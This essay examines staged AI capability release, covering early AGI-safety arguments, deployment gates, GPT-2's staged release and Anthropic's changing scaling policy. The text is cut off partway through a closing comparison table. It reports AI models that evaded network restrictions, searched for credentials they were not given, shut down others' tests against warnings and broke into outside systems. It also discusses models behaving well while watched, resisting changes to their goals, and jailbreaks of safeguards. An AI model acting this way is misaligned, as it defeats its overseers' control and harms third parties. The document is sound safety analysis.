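# Staged Capability Release: Developing AI Step by Step and Using What Is Observed to Make It Safer

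## What does it mean to let an AI develop only as far as its makers are comfortable?

In staged capability release, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) extend what a system can do, or who may use it, one step at a time, and study each step before taking the next. AI companies now practise versions of this when they train, use and release their products. An early, brief statement of the idea appears in *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015), a four-page conference paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cope with a wide range of tasks and surroundings, including ones its designers never foresaw. Bieger and colleagues wrote that developers should let an AI develop only "as far as we are comfortable with", and should improve every part of it, safety included, by learning from what they see it do.

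This approach combines two rules. The stopping rule is to develop the system no further than its makers are comfortable with. The learning rule is to watch the system within that limit and change whatever turns out to be wrong with it. Developers who only follow the stopping rule postpone a danger without learning anything about it, but without that rule they are doing ordinary trial and error, with no limit on how bad an error can get. The two rules also conflict slightly, because developers learn little from a system that only does easy, harmless tasks.

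Comfort is a feeling, and Bieger and colleagues offered no way to measure it. Companies now try to fill that gap with thresholds written down in advance. The researchers also treated safety as one more property of the system that improves with observation, rather than something to settle before building starts, and they needed an argument to make that view credible.

### The argument of 2015

Bieger and colleagues argued that an AGI must change with experience to handle unforeseen surroundings, so its behaviour depends on what happens to it as well as on its design. Because nobody can describe the world completely, even someone with the full source code could not predict what the system will do in the long run. They concluded that no mathematical proof could guarantee its safety, and that any proposal for making an AGI safe is weak conjecture until there is a running system to study.

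The same dependence on experience is also reassuring. Nobody can write in by hand all the knowledge that even a child uses, so builders would more likely follow Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion and build a "child" machine, which starts with very little and learns from surroundings that its teachers choose. When they first switch it on, it has no experience and only the hardware, energy and data that they allow it. It needs all of these to think, and it needs time to acquire knowledge.

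A baby-level system is too weak to defeat its keepers. It can't persuade them to release it or hide how intelligent it is. The usual objections to earlier proposals for confining, monitoring and resetting an AGI are that it could do these things, but they assume a superior mind. Bieger and colleagues thought the keepers of a baby-level system should have no great difficulty seeing whether it is radically improving itself, gathering computers or other resources, or learning about warfare.

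The remaining concern is speed. Some writers feared a "fast takeoff", in which an AI of roughly human level improves itself within days, hours or even seconds, too quickly for anyone to react. Bieger and colleagues were unsure that this could happen, but they pointed out that such growth requires better hardware or software, or new knowledge or skill. Their example is a system that learns to read and gains access to the internet. Whichever comes second gives the system a vast store of knowledge, so its keepers can refuse to allow that step. They added that even the most extravagant predictions do not involve a system going from fairly harmless to a threat to human existence in a single step. There is therefore a chance to intervene, and their sentence about comfort comes immediately after this point.

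This last inference is the weakest. "More than one step" could mean only two. The chance to intervene is useful only if developers can tell which step the system is on, and the number of steps doesn't ensure that they can. The argument therefore depends on the claim about detection, which Bieger and colleagues asserted in one sentence without describing a method.

They were also optimistic because even a capable AI might decide against attacking people. It would know that it can make mistakes, that a failed attempt could end in its own destruction, and that a stronger AI might be lying in wait. Another reason was that teachers could show a young system peaceful ways to reach its goals, and it would be unlikely to think of using skills it had never practised.

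The paper does not discuss deliberate misuse of AI, an omission that matters more now than when it was written. Developing an AI carefully does not fully prevent people from using it to do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

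### The people they were answering

Bieger and colleagues argued against the view that research should slow down or stop until theory could guarantee safety. As a source for that view, they cited Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less opposed to building AGI than the citation suggests. They thought that abandoning AGI research entirely was unworkable, since they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good. They reviewed a milder plan called differential progress, in which work on safety should outpace work on capability (what a system is able to do), so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. They also reviewed the opposite advice from Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whose argument is close to the reasoning about babies. Goertzel and Pitt recommended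 investing in AGI early, while tools and hardware are still primitive enough to keep progress slow.

The two sides were also closer on proof than they sounded. Both doubted that a guarantee of safety was within reach, but they disagreed about what to do without one. Sotala and Yampolskiy called formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has some stated property, the only way to reach high confidence that a system is safe. Yet they conceded that it might be impossible for a property as loose as "keeps respecting human values". They already had a warning from cryptography, where attackers had broken working versions of communication protocols that researchers had proved secure, because the proofs assumed things that did not hold in practice.

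Wang had argued the point three years earlier with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Muehlhauser asked for faster safety research and slower capability research. Wang answered that nobody can design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. He said that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety, but the result would be an ordinary computer program with no intelligence. He thought safety would come mostly from education, and that people would learn how to educate such systems by dealing with young ones, though he did not promise that this would work.

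Muehlhauser's best reply was that a capable system has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Teaching might then change the means the system uses but not its ends. Wang thought that the goals an adaptive system pursues drift with its experience and need not follow from the ones it began with. The disagreement matters a great deal because the learning rule is useful only while the system stays correctable. If Muehlhauser is right, developers would need to correct the system early, because they may be unable to do so later.

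Muehlhauser also asked whether Wang's faith in more research would extend to research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison. He said that nobody yet had the evidence or the arguments to ask other researchers to slow down, and neither man pursued the point further. Wang offered only the learning rule in this exchange. The 2015 paper adds the stopping rule, which brings it somewhat closer to Muehlhauser's position, because its authors would also slow down once a system made them uneasy.

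### The loop, and some words for it

Together, the two rules make a loop. Developers build something, observe it, judge what they have seen and repair what is wrong. Then they either let the system expand or stop. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) describes a version of this that Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, was working on at about the same time. Steunebrink wanted to grow an AI from a small seed of code through a curriculum. After each lesson, the teachers would test what the system had understood, then decide whether to go on, teach the lesson again or redesign the system. The system could also modify itself, but only in very small, reversible ways. Each change would be phased in slowly if experience supported it and dropped if it did not. The drawback is that people must spend long hours with the machine.

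Reversibility matters because a developer who cannot undo a change has to be right before making it. That requires the kind of advance proof that step-by-step development was meant to avoid.

The same loop describes current practice. A *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Present-day models learn to do this from examples in a process called *training*, which is the "build" part of the loop. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between its many simple processing units. These strengths are numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

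Developers observe a model in two ways. An *evaluation* is a test of its capability or behaviour under conditions the tester sets. *Monitoring* means watching what it does during training or use. When judging what they observe, developers need to distinguish capability from *alignment*, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. For example, one model may be able to break into a bank's computers but have no tendency to try, while another may try and fail. The second model is less aligned, though for now the first could do more damage in the wrong hands.

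A *stage* is a period in which developers keep a system's capability, users or permissions fixed and observe it. A *gate* is the decision at the end of a stage. Suppose a company has a new model that writes software. For a month, only the company's own engineers use it, on machines without an internet connection. If they find the model deleting files that nobody asked it to delete, the company can do one of three things at the gate: train the model further and repeat the month, return to the previous model, or decide that the fault is tolerable and connect the machines to the internet. The stopping rule forbids only the last option, and only if the company is uneasy about it.

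### Today's models do not grow up in front of their teachers

Bieger and colleagues pictured a machine that learns a little at a time while somebody watches. Developers now do most of the teaching in bulk. In pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the first and largest part of the process, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No teacher chooses each lesson based on how the last one went. Bieger and colleagues' 2015 paper used reading and internet access as its example of what careful keepers could withhold until they felt ready. Training now begins with examples from across the internet, so a model has absorbed that material before anyone asks it a question.

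Developers also have less control over the size of each step than a schoolteacher, who can teach a child addition without the child unexpectedly learning chemistry as well. Developers choose how much data and computing power to use, and then find out what the resulting system can do. Some capabilities appear unexpectedly during training, and Bengio and colleagues note that these are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up.

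The older picture fits the stages after pre-training better. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, much as Steunebrink meant to teach a lesson, test and teach again. Once the model is in use, they collect reports of problems and update it without repeating the expensive pre-training.

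A developer can still limit access at first, even when a model arrives knowing a great deal. The model may begin with no tools, no internet connection and a few dozen users, and gain tools, a connection and more users later. This gives the developer something like an infancy to work with, but only the model's permissions start out limited. The 2015 argument inferred that an AI was harmless because it was new, and that inference is weaker when a new model already knows so much.

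### Four assumptions

Staged release works only if, at every stage, the step is small, faults show early, someone notices and understands them, and the developer can and will stop. Later sections examine each of these four conditions.

Steps must be small because inspections are useless if a system turns dangerous between them. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished a soft takeoff, slow enough for people to keep correcting the system, from a hard one, in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. They warned that the first could turn into the second. To see how, let *h* be the share of development work that still needs people, and suppose that machines do the rest instantly. Development then runs at 1/*h* times its all-human pace. When *h* falls from 1 to 0.5, the pace only doubles, and everyone has time to adjust. When *h* reaches 0.01, development runs at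 a hundred times the original pace. Years of manageable steps are therefore poor evidence of how large the next one will be.

Bieger and colleagues argued that faults show early because a weak system, like a baby, lacks the skill to hide them. This reasoning fits a system that is weak at everything, but current models are expert at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already raised the possibility that an AGI with the wrong goals could behave well throughout its upbringing, a worry now known as the treacherous turn. A fault can also stay hidden without any pretence, because the situation that would trigger it has not come up yet.

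Noticing a fault requires deliberate tests, and Sotala and Yampolskiy collected several that earlier writers had proposed. Developers can mix questions with known answers in among the real ones, leave a tempting resource where the system is forbidden to go, or give several different systems the same problem and compare the results. Any of these tests may show that something is wrong, but none shows why, and a repair based on the wrong explanation may remove the symptom and leave the cause. This problem is common because researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

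Finally, a developer must be both able and willing to stop. It can lose the ability. Once it has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Sotala and Yampolskiy foresaw that people might come to rely on a confined AGI so heavily that resetting it would become impossible. Staying willing is harder when rivals do not wait, because the developer then loses more by waiting. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected an arms race to give developers a strong incentive to loosen the restrictions they had imposed. Bieger and colleagues compared AGI with nuclear energy and genetic engineering and asked for similar caution in the laboratory, but they did not discuss what a cautious laboratory should do when a rival is comfortable going further.

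## At what points can a developer hold a system back?

A developer can hold a model back before the training run starts, at checkpoints during the run, before each step in widening access, from its own staff to selected outsiders to anyone who signs up, and before publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, the model runs only on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so they can switch it off, although they can't undo what it has already done.

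The developer can also choose what to hold back. It can stage *capability*, by releasing a weaker model before a stronger one; *access*, by giving a model to a few people before many; or *permissions*, by starting the model with few tools and requiring a person to approve what it does. Limiting access mainly guards against misuse, because a company can vet fifty organisations but not a hundred million customers. It does little about a model that misbehaves unprompted, which can happen just as easily when the user is trustworthy. Limiting permissions helps with that problem but makes the model less useful.

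### Before and during training

Before a training run, there is no model to observe or to do harm, and the developer has only earlier and smaller models to go by. Cancelling then costs little, but the developer knows very little about the model it would be cancelling. A delay is most useful for preparation, such as securing the computers before they hold weights worth stealing. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave security as its reason for delaying the pre-training of a recent model, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios.

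During the training run, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, and test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an account of the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes this in detail. Anthropic ran automated tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons on several snapshots, including a version without the usual safeguards so that refusals would not hide a capability. It reported the highest score on each test. Tests in which experts worked with the model took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the finished model. Some of the most informative tests therefore measured a slightly different system from the one people later used.

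Training also produces evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic had an older model summarise several hundred thousand records of these attempts and flag the strange ones for researchers. In about 0.05% of training episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it take a shortcut. It succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case the researchers saw, it used the connection only for its task. But an unfinished model had still reached the internet against its developers' wishes, so harm is possible even during training. A developer can return to an earlier snapshot of the model, but that doesn't undo anything the model did on someone else's server.

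### Before the company's own staff use it

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable that the company added a 24-hour review before wide internal use. During the review, Anthropic kept the model out of the internal tools that would let it act on computers by itself, and gave it only to a small group of testers, who ran about a dozen sets of tests. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys, and others replayed a week of real requests from programmers. The testers found no sign of a consistent hidden goal and recommended proceeding. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

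This gate missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. Some of these versions searched a computer's memory for login credentials that staff had chosen not to provide. When asked to stop one test, another shut down every similar test anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic wrote that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions.

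It explained that the worst behaviour is rare and tends to appear in long working sessions, which automated tests imitate badly. A small group of testers also could not supply the variety of work that a whole company does. A longer review would help catch rare behaviour, but the lack of variety affects any gate of this kind, because restricting use to limit damage also limits what the developer can see.

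Using a model only internally is in some respects riskier than releasing it, even though no customers are involved. Staff at an AI company work close to the weights and to the code that trains the next model, and they use such models to build other models. They also relax their supervision as a model proves reliable. Anthropic's staff often gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked in with it less. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. If developers train later models on such data, they may pass on a fault that no outsider had the chance to find.

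The damage can also spread outside the company. During testing, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) breached the company's internal systems. They also hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta separately reported similar escapes from test environments. A company can stop its staff from using a model, as OpenAI did when it paused one of its internal models, but it can't undo a break-in at another firm.

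By November 2026, this had become a dispute about whether some models should ever be released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models of this kind for internal use. One idea was to let outsiders benefit only through products for particular fields.

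An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. That addresses concerns about release but not about internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It is hard to know how common these doubts are, because Mills' sources are anonymous and "many" is imprecise, but neither company denied them in the replies she reported.

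Whether it makes sense to keep a model internal depends on which risk the company is worried about. Keeping it internal protects well against outsiders using it for crime. But if the company fears losing control of it, internal use still leaves the model among the company's most sensitive systems, often with broad permissions, so the company would have to restrict its own staff's use as well.

### Before selected outsiders use it

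On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of outside organisations and said that it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find software flaws, which can help attackers break in as well as help defenders make repairs. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running that system just by connecting to it.

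The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

The limited stage was meant to give defenders a head start, since Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long. It was also meant to give the company time to develop safeguards for a wider release, and Anthropic planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, the slow part was the human work of checking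 and reporting flaws and repairing the software, which stays vulnerable until it is repaired.

A developer can cut off a partner if it knows who is using the model. Two weeks after Mythos was announced, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gotten access on the day of the announcement. They had been using the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Every partner and supplier is another possible route for unauthorized access, so access limits become harder to enforce as a release expands to more of them.

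Outside reviewers disagreed about whether the restriction was justified. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought on the first day that it sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in cybersecurity considered the alarm overblown. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Claude Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests.

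The measurements support a middle position. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier systems and significantly better at simulated attacks with several stages. The research organisation Epoch AI then compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the partners found many of them during a surge in spending on the search. A seven-month lead is a fair reason to restrict a model temporarily, but a weak reason to restrict it permanently.

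Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, worried more about what the model might do when given a difficult goal and some freedom than about hackers. Because the 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour, they argued that testing before release can no longer be the main means of control. They wanted more reliance on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Choosing trustworthy partners does little to reduce the danger from the model itself. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse, but left them to limit its permissions themselves.

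### Before general release

Anthropic wrote in its 2 June announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release such capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. The company had been working on the safeguards for months, so the first statement may only have meant that they were unfinished. Still, an outsider reading it could hardly have guessed that a public release was so close.

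Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, share the same underlying model but differ in their *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user receives a notice. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this affected less than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to be cautious, and they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers off, only to the Glasswing partners.

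Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. General release exposes the safeguards to far more people with far more time. To see what they try, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

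Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both models for everyone. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and it ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

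The company then trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 at first returned only to some American organisations. The episode showed that a developer can recall a model even after general release, as long as it still runs the model itself. Customers lost access for almost three weeks, and nobody could recall the answers the model had already given.

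Splitting a model in this way has since become more common. OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work.

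### Before the weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how people use the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open, and found that openness makes a model easier to study but its risks harder to manage. Researchers can examine a downloaded model much more thoroughly than one they can only use through a company's website. But other users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Large models need expensive hardware, which keeps casual users from running them but would not stop a well-funded attacker.

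Since the developer can't withdraw access later, it may prefer to release weaker versions first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Over those nine months, OpenAI watched for misuse and studied possible harms with outside partners.

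Researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered the model's text credible, and the largest version's text somewhat more so than the previous version's. A group at the Middlebury Institute concluded that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published that version.

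Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and of keeping other researchers from checking its work. Two researchers from Brown University also weakened the case for waiting when they trained and published their own copy of the largest version in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, considered GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the worry highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. That seems fair, but staged release has a weakness that GPT-2 was not capable enough to expose. Watching how the public uses a small model is informative about a larger one only if the two differ in degree rather than in kind. If a new capability first appears in the last model released, the public will have it permanently.

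In 2022, Stability AI tried to stage access instead when it released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It first let people use the model on hosted computers and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began, which cut short the time for observation. Solaiman warned that limiting downloads to approved people is generally unreliable, because researchers share files with one another and the developer can't monitor the sharing.

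Another developer can also cut a limited stage short by publishing a comparable model, so the developer who set up the stage may not decide when it ends. In June 2026, while Mythos 5 was still unavailable to most users, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the question of whom to trust with Anthropic's model irrelevant. That goes too far if defenders are using the delay to repair their software, since even a few months would help them.

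## Who decides whether to go further, and by what rule?

At each of these points, someone has to decide whether the model goes further. The 2015 advice to stop where "we" are no longer comfortable leaves open whose comfort counts. An engineer who has watched a model delete the wrong files, a chief executive with a product to sell, and a stranger who has to live with the result may all feel differently. Leicht (2026) still uses the word "comfortable" in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He describes pacing, a deliberate choice of how fast AI develops, as going faster "if we're comfortable with security and resilience" and slower if we are not, and adds that no one knows how to put this into operation.

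A written rule can improve on a feeling in two ways. The company can decide what would make it stop before a finished model and a launch date give it reasons not to, and outsiders can check whether it did what it promised. Both advantages shrink if the company can rewrite the rule as soon as it starts to constrain them. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The history of that policy shows both the usefulness and the weakness of such rules.

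### A promise to pause

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it could see what such models would be like.

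Anthropic backed the levels with a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this promise. Many readers took it as binding, although Anthropic could always amend the policy and had warned that it might drop central commitments if other developers did not accept similar ones.

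The rule changed what the company built. To meet the requirements of level 3, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, and it put the level's safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

Anthropic found it harder to follow the rule exactly. In October 2024, it listed several lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. A more serious lapse concerned the size of steps, which staged release depends on keeping small. The first version of the policy required a buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic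 had not designed its tests in one field to show this. Although it had the most detailed rule of any developer, it admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It relied on rough estimates and removed the fixed figure from the policy.

In May 2025, the month the level 3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic also narrowed the list of thieves they had to stop. It had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Each of these changes has a sensible explanation, but Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether it had kept the rule, and changed the rule when it had not, so outsiders had little to rely on except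 the company's explanations.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The company no longer promised to hold back whenever safeguards were missing. Anthropic gave three reasons.

One reason was that the thresholds were much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would also act when models reached its thresholds.

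The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that higher levels would need. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

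These reasons do not support the change equally well. Uncertainty about thresholds had not prevented Anthropic from following its own rule, because it had applied the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases. The uncertainty mainly weakened its case for asking others to do the same. If a safeguard cannot be built, a developer can still keep a promise to pause, but the pause will be long. The decision therefore rests on a further claim. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

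Critics say that Anthropic gave up the rule just as it was about to bind, and the timing lends them some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked. A rule written in advance is supposed to protect a company from second thoughts at such a moment. GovAI worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's openness, but it also implies that the old promise would probably have failed when Anthropic most needed to keep it.

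Anthropic replaced the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone, and two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are public targets, not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must describe the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

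The timetable limits what such a report can do. When Anthropic decides that a model already in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, by which time its staff may have used the model for weeks. GovAI valued the new documents for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

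### When Anthropic must now wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a delay in two situations, both of which concern only "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that plausibly have much to do with AI doing the research.

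Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which together has the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

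AI can do a great deal of the research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic does not count it as acceleration if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. The company has redefined the threshold twice since February and says it has been difficult to define precisely. Both delay clauses depend on the threshold, so changing its definition changes when Anthropic has to wait.

In the first situation, Anthropic is in the lead, meaning it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment until it has that argument, unless it comes to believe it has lost its significant lead.

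The second is that competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic must match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.

The two clauses leave a wide gap between them. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and that one rival cannot show that its model is safe. The first clause does not apply because Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful. One careless rival is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both duties. This follows directly from Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, but it means that the policy requires the least in the kind of race that worries people most.

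A further difficulty is that a company rarely knows what its competitors will have in six months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgement about whether a clause applies. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that conditional pauses in general have this problem, because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

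Neither delay clause applies below the threshold for automated research, even to models that could stand in for the world's few leading experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has a separate threshold for those models and says it will give them protections at least as strong as its present ones. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it does not require a pause.

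The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals impose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This exception is useful because that argument is the company's most tempting excuse for going ahead. However, the officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes when the exception applies.

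OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same decision under their own policies, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and the Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). The table compares the three policies.

| Company | What triggers the decision | Who signs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace its researchers, or a doubled rate of AI progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
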